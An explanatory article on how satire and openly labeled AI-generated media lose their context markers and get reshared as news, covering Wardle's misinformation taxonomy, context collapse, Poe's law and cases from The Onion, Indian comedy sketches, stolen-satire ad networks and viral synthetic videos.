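# Satire and labeled fiction that are reshared as fact

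## What does it mean for satire or labeled fiction to lose its context?

Satire exaggerates or invents things to mock or criticize, and its makers expect the audience to know this. Some of it circulates as fact among people who saw no sign that it was a joke. The same happens to other labeled fiction, meaning material whose original publisher says it is invented or synthetic, such as an AI-generated video with "made with AI" in the caption. The original publisher was honest, so any deception comes in when the work is reshared.

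Suppose a humor site, the *Harbor Gull*, runs the headline "Mayor to Charge Residents by the Minute for Park Benches" over an AI-generated picture of a parking meter next to a bench. The site's "About" page explains that every story is made up, and its social media bio includes the word "satire". A reader sends a screenshot of the headline and picture to a cousin who has never heard of the *Gull*. The cousin posts it in a neighborhood group with the comment "Did anyone vote for this?", and forty people share it. Someone else in the group recognizes the joke, finds the original article and republishes it word for word as news on a website that makes its money by getting angry readers to click.

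The *Gull*'s article is satire, and it is also parody, the comic imitation of a recognizable person, genre or outlet (here, the local news report). The picture is synthetic media, which means images, audio or video generated or substantially altered with AI. It would be a deepfake if it appeared to show the real mayor installing the meter. The article is not a hoax, because the maker of a hoax presents an invention as true and wants people to believe it. The cousin is not lying but is spreading misinformation, which is false or misleading content. The website owner is spreading disinformation, which is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. The owner is publishing stolen satire, which is satire copied from its source and republished without the disclaimer.

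Because these words depend on intent, an item can change category as people reshare it. According to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019), disinformation becomes misinformation once people share it in good faith. Satire starts as neither but can become either. The claim about park benches, with its wording unchanged, is a joke on the *Gull*'s page, a mistake in the neighborhood group and a lie on the website.

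A reshared item raises three separate questions: whether someone made it with AI, whether its maker meant it as fiction, and whether the person sharing it now presents it as fact. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. An AI detector, which estimates whether content is synthetic, helps answer only the first question, and a satire classifier, which estimates whether an item is satire, helps answer only the second. Neither can determine whether the person sharing the item is presenting it as fact.

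### The signs that go missing

A context marker is anything that lets an audience recognize an item as fiction. Context loss happens when people copy and reshare the item without its markers. How easily this happens depends on where the marker appears.

Some markers are inside the content, such as joke cues (an absurd detail or a silly name) and visible watermarks (a logo or text in the picture). Others surround the content: the account name, the caption, the "About" page, and any platform label, which is a notice that a social network shows with a post. Platform labels include process labels, which describe how someone made the content; satire labels, which identify the source as a publisher of humor; and harm labels, which warn that the content is false or could mislead. The remaining markers are in the file, and people need software to read them. Metadata is descriptive information that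 accompanies the picture or sound. Content Credentials are signed metadata, in a standard named C2PA, that record how someone made and edited the file. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal in the pixels or sound.

The screenshot in the example removed most of this context. It left out the bio and the "About" page, which are on the *Gull*'s own pages, and any metadata in the original file, because a screenshot is a new file. It kept the joke cues, and it would also keep a logo in the picture unless somebody cropped it out.

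Real satire sites usually identify themselves on an "About" or "Disclaimer" page, according to the fact-checking site Snopes, but their stories tend to reach social media with no disclaimer. First Draft's *Understanding Information Disorder*, a guide by the misinformation researcher Claire Wardle, contrasts this with a printed newspaper, where readers can see that they have turned to the opinion section or the cartoons. A post in a feed has few such cues, and it quickly loses its connection to the author once people turn it into screenshots and memes. Readers also can't rely on recognizing the source. Many Americans know *The Onion*, but Wardle counted 60 satirical sites on Wikipedia's list in September 2020.

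A marker can also stay on an image but be too faint to warn viewers. Snopes describes a picture from BustATroll, a self-described satire site, that showed Ilhan Omar, a Somali-born Muslim member of the US Congress, in front of a smoking World Trade Center tower. The story was that Omar had walked out of a 9/11 memorial service. The picture had a "satire" watermark, but viewers could barely make it out against the background. Dozens of hateful posts and threats against Omar followed.

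### Context collapse

Many writers would call what happened to the *Gull* "context collapse", though the phrase originally meant the merging of separate audiences online, so that a message reaches people it was not made for.

The anthropologist Michael Wesch used the term "context collapse" in a July 2008 blog post, which InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes in its collection of definitions. *YouTube and You* (Wesch, 2009) then developed the idea from a study of people who talk into a webcam with no particular viewer in mind. Wesch and 15 student assistants watched more than 20,000 videos and closely examined over 500 of these personal ones. People talking face to face can adjust what they say to suit who is present, but people talking to a webcam can't, because the viewer could be anyone, now or years later. Wesch describes this as "an infinite number of contexts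 collapsing upon one another". First-time vloggers often reported spending hours at the camera trying to decide what to say.

Alice Marwick and danah boyd seem to have arrived at the phrase "context collapse" independently; boyd had been writing about "collapsed contexts" since 2002. For *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately* (2010; in print 2011), they asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their tweets and got 226 responses from 181 people. They argue that social media "collapse multiple audiences into single contexts", so that a person can no longer speak one way to friends and another way to an employer. In 2014 the sociologists Davis and Jurgenson divided the concept into context *collusion*, which is intentional, as when someone announces a breakup to everybody on Facebook at once, and context *collision*, which is unintentional. The literature review that preceded their paper,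 The Society Pages' *Context Collapse* (2013), illustrates how audiences merge with a picture of someone drinking at a fraternity party that reaches the person's boss and mother.

Szabla and Blommaert object that the idea of context collapse rests on an imagined past in which communication was simple and everyone knew who was listening. That is a fair complaint about some versions of the idea, but The Society Pages had already acknowledged that weddings and funerals always mixed people's social circles, and claimed only that social media made the mixing normal.

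With satire, context collapse happens to the audience and context loss happens to the item, so either can occur without the other. A recommendation algorithm causes collapse without loss when it shows the *Gull*'s original post, including its bio, to a newcomer to the town who takes it for the local paper. A fan who pastes the bare screenshot into a chat with other fans causes loss without collapse, and they all still get the joke. The problem is worst when both happen. *Breaking down the term "Fake News"* (2019), by the Singapore fact-checking group Black Dot Research, describes an *Onion* piece about Osama bin Laden that Yahoo News reproduced with no indication that it was satire. Readers in Singapore didn't see *The Onion*'s name, and they may also have missed jokes that depended on American culture. Restoring the name would have helped only those who knew what *The Onion* was.

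Marwick and boyd also noticed context loss, though they didn't name it. They observed that people often alter the messages they retweet, which "may lose any reference to the original". Later writers have stretched the term "context collapse" to cover this loss and other problems. In *How Sora 2 Mainstreams the Collapse Between Irony and Information*, a column on the video generator that OpenAI released in September 2025, anlen and Cizek write that generative video "enables context collapse at scale". They mean that anyone can now make lifelike footage of events that never happened, which erodes the shared sense of what is real that satire needs. The worry is reasonable, but it is a separate problem from merged audiences and missing labels.

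### Poe's law

Readers can take a joke seriously even in its original context. In 2005, in a debate about creationism on the message board Christian Forums, one user told another that without the winking smiley, people might have taken the post seriously. Nathan Poe replied with a self-described law. According to Dictionary.com's entry on *Poe's Law*, Poe held that a parody of a creationist will always fool somebody unless it includes a smiley or some other "blatant display of humor". In its general form, the law is that some readers will mistake a parody of extreme views for a sincere statement unless the author signals the intent. People also apply the law to sincere statements that look like parody.

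Poe's wording is too strong to prove, and it is best read as a rule of thumb about how weak joke cues are. It explains why losing context does so much damage. A deadpan parody imitates its target closely, so its author often leaves few cues in the text and relies on the masthead or account name, which a screenshot leaves out. The philosopher Scott Aikin extended the discussion from religion to politics in *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse* (2012). He also warned that people who keep invoking the law against their opponents may entrench the polarization that made the parody believable.

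### Does satire belong on a list of misinformation?

The best-known list of kinds of false content includes satire that can be mistaken for fact. Wardle published it in February 2017, in First Draft's *Fake news. It's complicated*, as an alternative to the catch-all term "fake news". She arranged seven types on a scale that loosely measures intent to deceive, with satire at the low end. Research on misinformation was about to grow rapidly. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, found 118 academic papers from 2011 with "misinformation" in their title, abstract or other metadata, and 3,380 from 2023.

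| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Satire or parody | No intention to harm, but potential to fool |
| False connection | Headlines, pictures or captions that do not match the content |
| Misleading content | Genuine information in a slanted or partial form |
| False context | Genuine content with a false account of what it shows |
| Imposter content | Falsehoods under the name or logo of a real source |
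| Manipulated content | Genuine text or images that someone has altered |
| Fabricated content | Wholly invented content |

The list spread widely. Reporters Without Borders' *Types of Disinformation Online* adopts it, and so does a technical paper, *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

Some people objected to the first entry as soon as it appeared. In First Draft's later guide, Wardle grants that intelligent satire is a form of art. She defends the entry because some people use the word "satire" as cover for rumors, and because honest satire gets separated from its author as it spreads. The second point accurately describes how satire spreads, but it is an odd reason to classify the satire itself. In Wardle's own French example, the satirical site *Le Gorafi* joked before the 2017 presidential election that the candidate Emmanuel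 Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands. Hyper-partisan Facebook pages then repeated the claim with real footage of Macron wiping his hands on a factory visit. Wardle presents this as a case of using the satire label as a deliberate tactic, but the Facebook pages deceived people, and nothing in the account suggests that *Le Gorafi* meant to.

The list has a category that better fits what those pages did. Under "false context", First Draft discusses a photograph of a child in a cage that drew more than 20,000 retweets in the summer of 2018. Protesters against US immigration policy had staged the scene at Dallas City Hall two days earlier, and the person who shared the photograph did not know it was staged. A staged photograph shared without its explanation is much like satire shared without its byline. Wardle nevertheless classifies satire by what the author made, although she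 classifies the photograph by what the sharer did with it.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman faces a related problem in *Lawful but Awful* (2025), which sorts harmful content by truth and intent, so that a false statement made without malice counts as misinformation. Read literally, this would include every article in *The Onion*, because the classification ignores whether the audience is supposed to know the statement is false. Chesterman avoids this conclusion by insisting that a statement should not be targeted only because it is untrue, and he cites an episode in Singapore as a warning.

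On September 5, 2019, Singapore's Media Literacy Council, which runs public education and advises the government, posted an infographic on Facebook that listed satire as a form of fake news. Parliament had passed a law against online falsehoods that May, after ministers promised it would not touch satire, and many readers took the post to mean that it would. "SATIRE is not fake news lah," wrote the social media personality Mr Brown, as Black Dot Research reports. The council took the post down on September 7 and apologized the next day for having given "the wrong impression that satire was fake news". The apology drew more criticism because the infographic had said exactly that, according to the news report *Media Literacy Council apologises for 'confusion' after labelling satire*.

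The same six forms also appear in the Media Literacy Council's *Get Smart with Sherlock*, a guide to fake news, with the sensible remark that satire "may fool people unfamiliar with the website, or event mentioned". The council had supplied 32,000 copies to 29 schools before it stopped distribution in August, the government told parliament in the Ministry of Communications and Information's *MCI's response to PQ on Media Literacy Council* (2019). The law minister, K Shanmugam, guessed that the error came from a similar chart that a witness had shown a parliamentary committee. He repeated in the Ministry of Law's *Doorstop Interview by Minister K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs and Law* (2019) that the law covers only false statements that, objectively, people would see as statements of fact.

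Black Dot Research was less critical of the council than most, arguing that badly made satire can become a source of fake news. It also noted that fact-checkers disagree about how to rate satire. PolitiFact had no separate category for satire and rated it false, while Snopes had a "Labeled Satire" rating. Black Dot thought that rating was too generous to anyone who declares all their posts satirical after the fact. Snopes now also uses "Originated as Satire", which fits the screenshot in the neighborhood group.

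## How did written satire and comedy sketches come to be taken for news?

The most famous case of an audience taking fiction for news is mostly a myth. On October 30, 1938, Orson Welles's theater company performed H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* on CBS radio, partly as news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. An announcer introduced it as a play, but people who tuned in late missed the introduction. Newspapers reported mass panic the next day, and in 1940 the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that the broadcast had frightened about 1.2 million of its six million listeners. Later researchers found that the reports of panic were exaggerated. In 2013, the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued that the audience was much smaller than Cantril thought, because a ratings survey of 5,000 households that night found only about 2 percent listening to the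 play. They also noted that newspapers had a motive to make radio look dangerous, since it was taking their advertising.

More recent mistakes are easier to check because newspapers and broadcasters made them in public, and anyone can compare their versions with the originals. The comparison shows how a joke lost the signs that it was a joke, but not how many people believed it.

### *The Onion* in Beijing and Tehran

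In May 2002 *The Onion* reported that Congress would move to Charlotte or Memphis unless it got a new Capitol. The article parodied American sports teams, which threaten to leave a city to get a new stadium. In the passage that The Christian Science Monitor's *Beijing Evening News US Congress threatens to relocate* quotes, the Speaker of the House complains that the old building has bad sight lines and too few concession stands. A picture showed the proposed replacement, with a retractable dome.

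The news agency AP (2002) reported that on June 3 the *Beijing Evening News* ran the story as news, including the detail about the dome, and did not credit *The Onion*. A freelance writer had sold the piece to the paper, and a manager there said the editors didn't know where it came from. The publication's name, the clearest sign that the story was satire, was therefore missing before any editor saw the text. The only remaining signs were the jokes, and readers needed to know about American stadium disputes to understand most of them.

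The editors vetted the story, but not for truth. A manager in the foreign news department told AP that the paper considers whether a report is hostile to the country concerned or would hurt relations with it, and this story raised neither concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing Newspaper Retreats, Apologizes for Capitol Gaffe* reports that the international news editor at first ruled out a correction and challenged the American reporter to prove the story false. About a week after publication, the paper's Washington correspondent found the matching passages in *The Onion*, and the paper apologized to its readers. It now knew the story was false but mistook it for a hoax rather than satire, describing *The Onion* in the apology as one of several small American papers that invent odd news "to trick people into noticing them" and make money.

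Ten years later the Fars News Agency, which is close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, picked up an *Onion* story headlined "Gallup Poll: Rural Whites Prefer Ahmadinejad To Obama". Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was then Iran's president. Mackey (2012), in *Iranian News Agency Plagiarizes The Onion*, compared the two versions line by line. Fars kept the headline, added a Tehran dateline and changed "have a beer" to "have a drink". It also cut a description of Ahmadinejad as a man who had repeatedly denied the Holocaust and had political prisoners executed. Whoever edited the story apparently read it closely enough to make it acceptable in Tehran but still believed the poll was real. The cut also removed one of the better clues that the story was a joke, because no polling company would describe a candidate that way.

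The attribution problem was subtler than in Beijing. Iran Times explains that the Fars writer credited the story to Gallup, a real polling company, so nothing alerted the senior editors. It is not unusual for a reporter to name the pollster instead of the newspaper that reported the poll, but here the reference to Gallup was part of the satire.

Fars had already made the same mistake in Persian. A blogger who follows the Iranian press noticed that version two days before the English one appeared, and at least two other Iranian news sites, Hayat and Mehr, repeated it. Fars removed the English report within two hours, by its own account, and apologized two days later. In the apology, quoted in International Business Times' *Iran News Agency Admits Onion Goof But Claims Ahmadinejad Would Beat Obama*, Fars maintained that most Americans would prefer "anyone outside the US political system" to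 Obama in a free poll. It also listed other outlets that *The Onion* had fooled, including the *Beijing Evening News*. *The Onion*'s editor joked in response that Fars was a subsidiary that had served as its Middle Eastern bureau since the 1980s.

### How Kim Jong Un became the sexiest man alive

AP's *North Korea joke slips over China's Great Firewall* is the best record of a satire label disappearing, and follows one joke through four Chinese websites. On November 14, 2012, *The Onion* named the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un its "Sexiest Man Alive". A week later ifeng.com, the site of Hong Kong's Phoenix TV, ran a story about it that said in the second paragraph that *The Onion* was a satirical news organization.

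A few hours later, the state-run site Yangtse.com in Nanjing rewrote the ifeng.com story, replacing the explanation with comments from ifeng.com's readers. One of them said that people who found Kim sexy "do deserve the name Onion". Five days later, the website of the *Guangming Daily* in Beijing shortened the Yangtse.com version, citing it as the source. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, took the story from the *Guangming Daily* site and added a slideshow of 55 photographs. The World (2012) noted that the *Korea Times*, South Korea's oldest English-language newspaper, also reprinted the piece.

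The story was mistaken for news because one sentence was missing, and later republishers could have noticed only by tracing the story back two or three sites. The rules of Chinese news made such checking unlikely. Jeremy Goldkorn, who ran a firm that researched Chinese media, told AP that outlets could freely republish and edit each other's stories as long as they credited the source somewhere on the page. The *Guangming Daily* credited its source, but that source was itself a copy. The editor responsible learned that the story was a joke only when AP called, and she was not worried. "Even if it was satire, the report itself was true," she said, which is a strange defense unless she meant that the report matched the outlet it came from.

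The content also suited the people repeating it. Poynter's *People's Daily takes down Kim Jong-Un sexiest man alive slideshow* quotes the writer Adam Minter, who argued that Chinese state editors like stories in which foreigners praise things they usually criticize, and that Kim's image reflected partly on China as his patron. This is one commentator's reading, and carelessness would explain the episode almost as well. The *People's Daily* took its versions down on November 28, after realizing they were a spoof, but the *Guangming Daily*'s copy was still online that day.

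### Sketches without their beginning or end

Cutting a video sketch is often enough to strip it of context, even though viewers, unlike readers, can see the actors and hear how they deliver their lines.

In April 2020 a YouTube channel called Chandan Mishra uploaded an 11-minute comedy in Maithili, a language spoken in the Indian state of Bihar. A little over seven minutes in, a bride discovers that her groom is chewing tobacco during the ceremony and slaps him. The channel described its videos as comedy, and Ramlal, a character in many of them, played the groom. In 2021 somebody posted only the slap on Instagram, where it went viral (BN, 2021, *Fact Check*). The clip left out the first seven minutes, any later punchline and the channel's description. Viewers who didn't follow Maithili comedy had no reason to recognize Ramlal.

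News channels then reported the clip as a real wedding. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, lists NDTV, Times Now, News18 and several others, all of which credited the same Instagram account. Aaj Tak, a Hindi channel, looped 35 seconds of footage to fill three minutes and deleted its tweet about the story only after Alt News published its findings. BN's fact-checkers found the full sketch without difficulty by searching the web for still frames from the clip.

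News outlets still seem to mistake fiction for fact. Logically Facts reported that in May 2023, NDTV's Hindi site, Zee News and News24 all presented a scripted 2021 video as real footage of a man beating his son-in-law for demanding a motorcycle as dowry. One post of the video got 792,400 views. The Quint's *Fact-Check* on a similar wedding video says that most of these productions look harmless, but that people also use them to stir up hostility between religious communities.

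People shared a comedy sketch from Iraq as proof that Palestinians fake their injuries. In the clip, a man hops on his bandaged leg and then switches to the other. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact matched the buildings in the background to a location in Baghdad, near the address on the Instagram account that first posted the clip, and found no mention of Gaza or Palestinians in the original post. The people sharing it were right that the injury was an act but wrong about who was acting and why, so a label reading "staged" would have supported their false claim.

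Editing can also cover a marker inside the picture. In 2008, *The Onion* posted a mock morning show on YouTube about Disney growing child stars in a genetics laboratory. Full Fact's *No, video does not show real TV report on Disney* (2025) examined a Facebook version that had reached 1.2 million views. The original opens with a title sequence reading "Onion News Network", and the same words run under a logo in the corner. The Facebook version partly hid the logo and added the text "DISNEY Child CLONES On Tv?" over the clip. Some commenters believed the report, although Full Fact didn't try to count them.

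### A parody with no label to lose

Sometimes even the original has hardly any sign that it is satire. On October 12, 2026, a YouTube creator who calls himself Graham Dot Zip posted a video titled "I Sent an AI to My Job Interview. So Did the Company." In it, an AI assistant named Victor represents him before an AI recruiter. Victor exaggerates his experience, suggests that he would accept $60,000 a year and gets stuck with the recruiter in an endless round of goodbyes. Other people copied the video and reposted it as real. Lead Stories emailed the creator for its *Fact Check* (2026), published six days after the upload, and he confirmed that his videos are parody and that he doesn't attend real interviews.

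The title and caption presented the story as something that had happened to him, and Lead Stories mentions no parody label. Viewers had to infer the joke from how badly the interview went. The use of AI in real job interviews also made the premise less absurd. The hiring platform Greenhouse reported that 63 percent of the 2,950 job candidates it surveyed had been interviewed by an AI.

The creator added that the scenes are "staged but not scripted", because he doesn't give the AI systems lines. The AI responses in the video are therefore genuine, but the job interview is fictional. Viewers already knew from the title that Victor's voice was synthetic, so an AI detector that correctly identified it would have added no new information.

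### Headlines, screenshots and quotations

Many people stop reading a satirical story before they reach the jokes. R. Kelly Garrett, a communications researcher at Ohio State University, told Lever in *Posing as satire, misinformation spreads online* that a satirical headline "sounds like so many other headlines" to someone who doesn't know the news. In February 2012, the Facebook page of US congressman John Fleming shared an *Onion* report on an "$8 billion Abortionplex" in Kansas with the comment "abortion by the wholesale". The article described a 900,000-square-foot building with the amenities of a shopping mall. AP couldn't tell whether Fleming or an aide posted it. Whoever did may have read the whole article, but the headline alone would have been enough to prompt the comment.

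Satirists sometimes remove the context that marks their work as satire themselves. In September 2011, *The Onion* posted live updates on Twitter about a fictional hostage crisis in which members of Congress were threatening a group of schoolchildren. The posts appeared under its own name, but readers saw each sentence without the website's layout and surrounding stories. The Capitol Police announced an investigation.

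A screenshot goes a step further, because it has no link. A doubtful reader of a shared article can click through to the "About" page, but a reader of a screenshot has to search for the source, and has to doubt the claim first. The publisher can't fix the problem afterward either, since adding a disclaimer to the original does nothing to pictures of it. (This permanence has its uses. *The New York Times* kept a screenshot of the Fars report, which is how Mackey could still show it after Fars deleted it.)

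Satire can also lose its label when someone repeats it aloud. *No joke* (Chopra, Kulundu and Salem, 2022) reports that in September 2022 the French television presenter Pascal Praud attributed remarks to the country's energy minister that a parody Twitter account had made up. Viewers heard the quotation and the minister's name but had no account name to check. The article also describes a harder case, a story that soccer's rules for the World Cup in Qatar forbade players to celebrate goals because it was "too gay". The story came from the satirical section of *Die Welt*, an otherwise serious German newspaper. Readers who missed the section's name would have found the story more credible because of the newspaper's name.

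### Stolen satire and the advertising that pays for it

People who steal and republish satire deliberately remove the signs that it is fiction, whereas the people discussed so far may only have been careless. They often steal from Christopher Blair of Maine, who runs a network of sites called America's Last Line of Defense. Blair calls his work satire, but critics describe it as bait for conservatives. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2020) quotes a notice on one of his sites saying that "everything on this website is fiction" and that anyone who believes it should have their head examined. In early December 2019, another of Blair's sites published a story about a huge Trump rally in Chicago that never took place. On December 23, AJUAnews.com, a site registered that month, posted the story as news. The photograph showed the 1985 Live Aid concert.

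In *How a disinformation network exploited satire to become a popular source*, an investigation for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Funke (2020) found that the copy had drawn nearly 200,000 likes, shares and comments on Facebook, against around 14,000 for Blair's version. The comparison can't establish that the missing disclaimer caused the difference, because the network's stories also circulated in large pro-Trump and Fox News fan groups, which could account for much of the gap.

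Funke then searched domain records and the tracking codes Google assigns to sites that carry its ads. Many of the sites shared the same 13 codes. Funke concluded that at least 104 sites appeared to belong to one operator, apparently a Pakistani man who bought and sold websites. AFP later summarized this as more than 100 websites publishing political satire out of context during the 2020 US election campaign. That slightly oversimplifies the finding, because many of the sites republished satire but others covered subjects such as quilting, and some of the copied stories came from conspiracy sites. The finding also covers only one network at the start of the campaign, so it cannot show how much stolen satire was republished that year.

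The business works because advertisers pay for attention, whatever attracts it. *The more outrageous, the better* (Gillin, 2017) describes the two usual arrangements. In the first, a site owner joins an advertising network such as Google AdSense, which chooses the ads. When a reader clicks on one, the advertiser pays the network, often a fraction of a cent, and the network passes a share to the site. In the second, the owner installs a grid of "sponsored" stories with lurid pictures and earns money when readers click through to other sites. Either way, the owner needs many visitors and very little else. Stealing an article saves the cost of writing one, and the owner can choose jokes that have already made people angry enough to share them.

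How much this pays is uncertain, because most of the figures come from the owners. Two men who ran a site called LibertyWriters claimed to make up to $40,000 a month before the 2016 election. The operator Funke traced said in a 2014 forum post that he made around $1,000 a month from AdSense, and in 2019 he complained that he had spent almost $100,000 over eight years to get his sites to rank in search results. Some owners have other ways to earn money. Several links on AJUAnews prompted readers to download antivirus software they didn't need, and earlier thieves of Blair's stories, in countries such as Macedonia and Kosovo, tried to install malware.

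Google announced in November 2016 that sites that misrepresent themselves could no longer use AdSense, yet AJUAnews was using it three years later. Facebook removed several of the network's pages for spam and fake accounts after PolitiFact flagged them. Blair asks fans to report the copycats to fact-checkers.

Social media users were still sharing satire as fact before the 2024 US election. Chopra, Goldhamer and Wade (2024) reported in *'Stolen satire' feeds US election misinformation* that some passed on a claim from Blair's network that the Minnesota Vikings football team had denounced Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. Others shared a story from the left-leaning *Halfway Post* that a conservative policy plan would make women carry "period passports". Blair doubts that everyone who shares such stories believes them, and thinks many people pass along whatever they want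 to hear.

### What the routes have in common

The people who copied these jokes, whether thieves, translators or busy editors, wanted the claim. Information about who had made the joke, and why, was in a second paragraph, a channel description or the first seven minutes of a video. Leaving it out took no effort and usually made the story shorter and better.

Hardly anyone traced the material back further than the copy they took it from. The *Guangming Daily* cited Yangtse.com and the Indian channels cited an Instagram account, but both of those copies had already lost the marker identifying them as satire or comedy. People discovered the mistakes by finding the original or asking its maker, which took a web search in one case and an email in another.

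Corrections then spread no better than the markers had. Each outlet could fix only its own copy, and the others kept circulating. Full Fact traced the Iraqi sketch to Baghdad in 2024, and had to do it again when the clip reappeared with the same claim.

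## How do openly synthetic images and videos get reshared as real?

Readers can sometimes recognize a satirical article by its jokes even after it loses its label. Many AI-generated videos contain no jokes and show something surprising but just about possible, such as a shark beside a dock or a prime minister announcing an unpopular rule. Apart from small glitches in the picture, the label may be the only sign that the event never happened.

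### The kangaroo with a boarding pass

In late May 2025, an Instagram account called Infinite Unreality posted a ten-second video of a small kangaroo holding a boarding pass at an airport gate while a woman argues with an airline employee. Know Your Meme's *Emotional Support Kangaroo Rejected Entry To Plane* dates the post to May 25, and Lead Stories to May 26. The post carried several signs that the video was synthetic. The Quint found Instagram's "AI Info" tag on it. The account's name was a hint, as was the line "Your Daily Dose of Unreality" in its bio. The video also contained an infinity symbol, which the maker often uses as a signature. The post got more than 970,000 likes in three days.

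On May 26 an X user, @itsme_urstruly, posted the video with a caption about the cute kangaroo waiting for someone to scan its pass. The post did not include the tag, account name or bio from Instagram. Its only marker was "(ai)", which the user had added at the very end of the caption. This version got over 177,000 likes and 23,000 reposts in two days.

On May 27 DramaAlert, an account that covers internet gossip, posted the video with the caption "Emotional support kangaroo rejected entry to plane". The "(ai)" was missing too, and the caption read like a headline. Within a day the post had 41 million views, 223,000 likes and 26,000 reposts.

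Know Your Meme lists these posts in order but doesn't establish that DramaAlert copied the earlier X post. If DramaAlert took the clip straight from Instagram, that one repost removed every marker outside the picture. It is also unknown whether the account's operator realized the video was synthetic.

That same day, another X user quoted DramaAlert's post to ask whether the kangaroo was really holding the boarding pass, and got 680,000 likes in a day, three times as many as DramaAlert's post. The quoted post was still attached, but it didn't disclose that the video was synthetic. Other people made memes from a still image of the kangaroo. Lead Stories pointed out two clues in the video that a still can't show. The two people speak no existing language, and a ring suddenly appears on the passenger's bare finger.

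The labeled Instagram post got more likes than DramaAlert's, and the accounts had different followings, so these figures don't show that hiding the label made the video popular. They also don't show how many viewers the video fooled. Waite (2025), in *Infinite Unreality*, writes that a significant portion of the audience took the scene for real life, but the evidence is a handful of people who said so on X.

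Waite also interviewed the maker, an anonymous 25-year-old tech worker in Los Angeles, who called everything on the account "shitposting" with "nothing of actual substance". He said that he always aims for a realistic style, had known that it would trick somebody at some point, and was glad he had done it. He avoids Google's video generator Veo 3 because its results look too good, and he thinks imperfection is "the key to deception". The video had a label, so it counts as labeled fiction, but its maker was hoping that some people would miss the label. (The Quint doesn't report whether he or Instagram added the tag.)

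### Removing a marker on purpose

Deliberate removal of a label is hard to prove, because a missing label looks the same whether someone deleted it or just didn't copy it. The clearest example is from October 2025, when a TikTok account was promoting the "Basin Creek retirement village" with clips of elderly people in punning Halloween costumes, such as a "J" walker and a "waist" of time. Neither the village nor the people exist. PolitiFact found the same videos under the same username on the app for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which puts a visible watermark on its videos. The creator had removed the watermark from the TikTok versions.

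The remaining disclosure was the phrase "fictional world" in the TikTok description. The account also linked to a gift shop that sold shirts for $29.99 each and promised in a pop-up that purchases would "help keep Basin Creek running". The shop's website didn't mention that the village was fictional. One of the videos had 1.9 million likes on Instagram by October 30, and many commenters praised the residents. PolitiFact doesn't quote the creator on why the watermark was removed. The shop's appeal for money to support a fictional retirement home makes a dishonest motive plausible, though some people probably remove watermarks because they are ugly.

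The fake Kamala Harris ad that Elon Musk posted is harder to classify. On July 26, 2024, the day after Harris released her first presidential campaign ad, the conservative YouTuber Christopher Kohls, known as Mr. Reagan, published a version in which a clone of her voice said things she had never said. According to ABC10, Kohls said on both YouTube and X that it was a parody, and the YouTube video also had a label for altered or synthetic content.

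Musk, who owns X, shared the video that evening in a new post, with the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. 10News explains that the repost function would have kept Kohls's text and the word "parody" with the video. Two or three days later, Quartz put the views at 14.4 million for Kohls's post and almost 130 million for Musk's. *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024) gives 123 million for Musk's. Some people may have seen both posts, but the version without a disclaimer clearly had a much larger audience.

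ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice* reports that by late Sunday Musk had said the video was satire and pinned Kohls's post to his profile, with a pun about parody not being a crime. But he said this in separate posts, and on Monday morning Quartz still found no label on the copy that most people had seen. Musk's intent on Friday is unknown. The emoji suggests that he thought the video was funny, and he may have assumed that everyone would see the joke. Kohls, who later went to court over California's laws on such videos, called it "just a fun video" and said its critics were looking for a way to attack Musk.

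### Reposting without the caption

When an image is reshared, its caption is easier to lose than a watermark is to remove. In March 2023, after Donald Trump said he expected to be arrested, Eliot Higgins used the image generator Midjourney to depict the arrest. Higgins founded Bellingcat, an outlet that investigates using publicly available evidence. He posted 50 images on Twitter, now X, with the caption "Making pictures of Trump getting arrested while waiting for Trump's arrest". In an interview quoted in the Press Herald, Higgins said he was "just mucking about" and thought perhaps five people would retweet them. Two days later the posts had nearly five million views.

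Higgins's caption made it clear that he had made the pictures but didn't mention AI, and he named Midjourney only in a reply to a commenter, according to Lead Stories (2023). Anyone who saved a picture and posted it again left out the caption and the reply. Another account posted some of the pictures the next day. The Quint found copies captioned "Donald Trump has been arrested downtown Washington DC", although the prosecutors who were about to charge Trump were in New York. It isn't clear from the wording whether the person who wrote that caption invented the arrest or believed it had happened.

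Higgins wasn't the first to post fake pictures of the arrest. PolitiFact traced others, posted on March 18, to two accounts whose descriptions hinted that the pictures were fake. One described itself as a parody of the activist James O'Keefe, and the other had a bio that read "a.i. whisperer Threatening democracy".

Higgins later said Midjourney appeared to have banned him, and BuzzFeed News found that the service no longer accepted the word "arrested" in a prompt. If Midjourney banned him because of the confusion, it acted against someone who had been open about what he was doing and did nothing about the people who had dropped the caption.

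Synthetic video has improved much since then, but videos still lose their captions in the same way. Lead Stories examined the following five videos in autumn 2026. For three of them, the earliest upload it found had an AI label.

| Video | Earliest upload identified | AI label on that upload | Later post on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin shouting in parliament | September 9, TikTok | Yes | December 6, in Polish |
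| Plane spinning on a runway | September 26, TikTok | Yes | September 28, in Hindi |
| Susan Dell dancing | October 16, Instagram | Yes | October 28, in English |
| Ship under a giant wave | Unknown; a labeled copy dates from March 14, Instagram | Unknown | October 5, in English |
| Police clearing a camp in Madrid | November 3 or earlier, TikTok | Not reported | December 1, in English |

All five videos ended up on X, without the labels that three of them are known to have had on TikTok or Instagram. Fact-checkers choose videos that are already spreading, and a labeled original makes a check easier to finish, so five such cases can't show how often labels get lost or whether X is worse than other networks.

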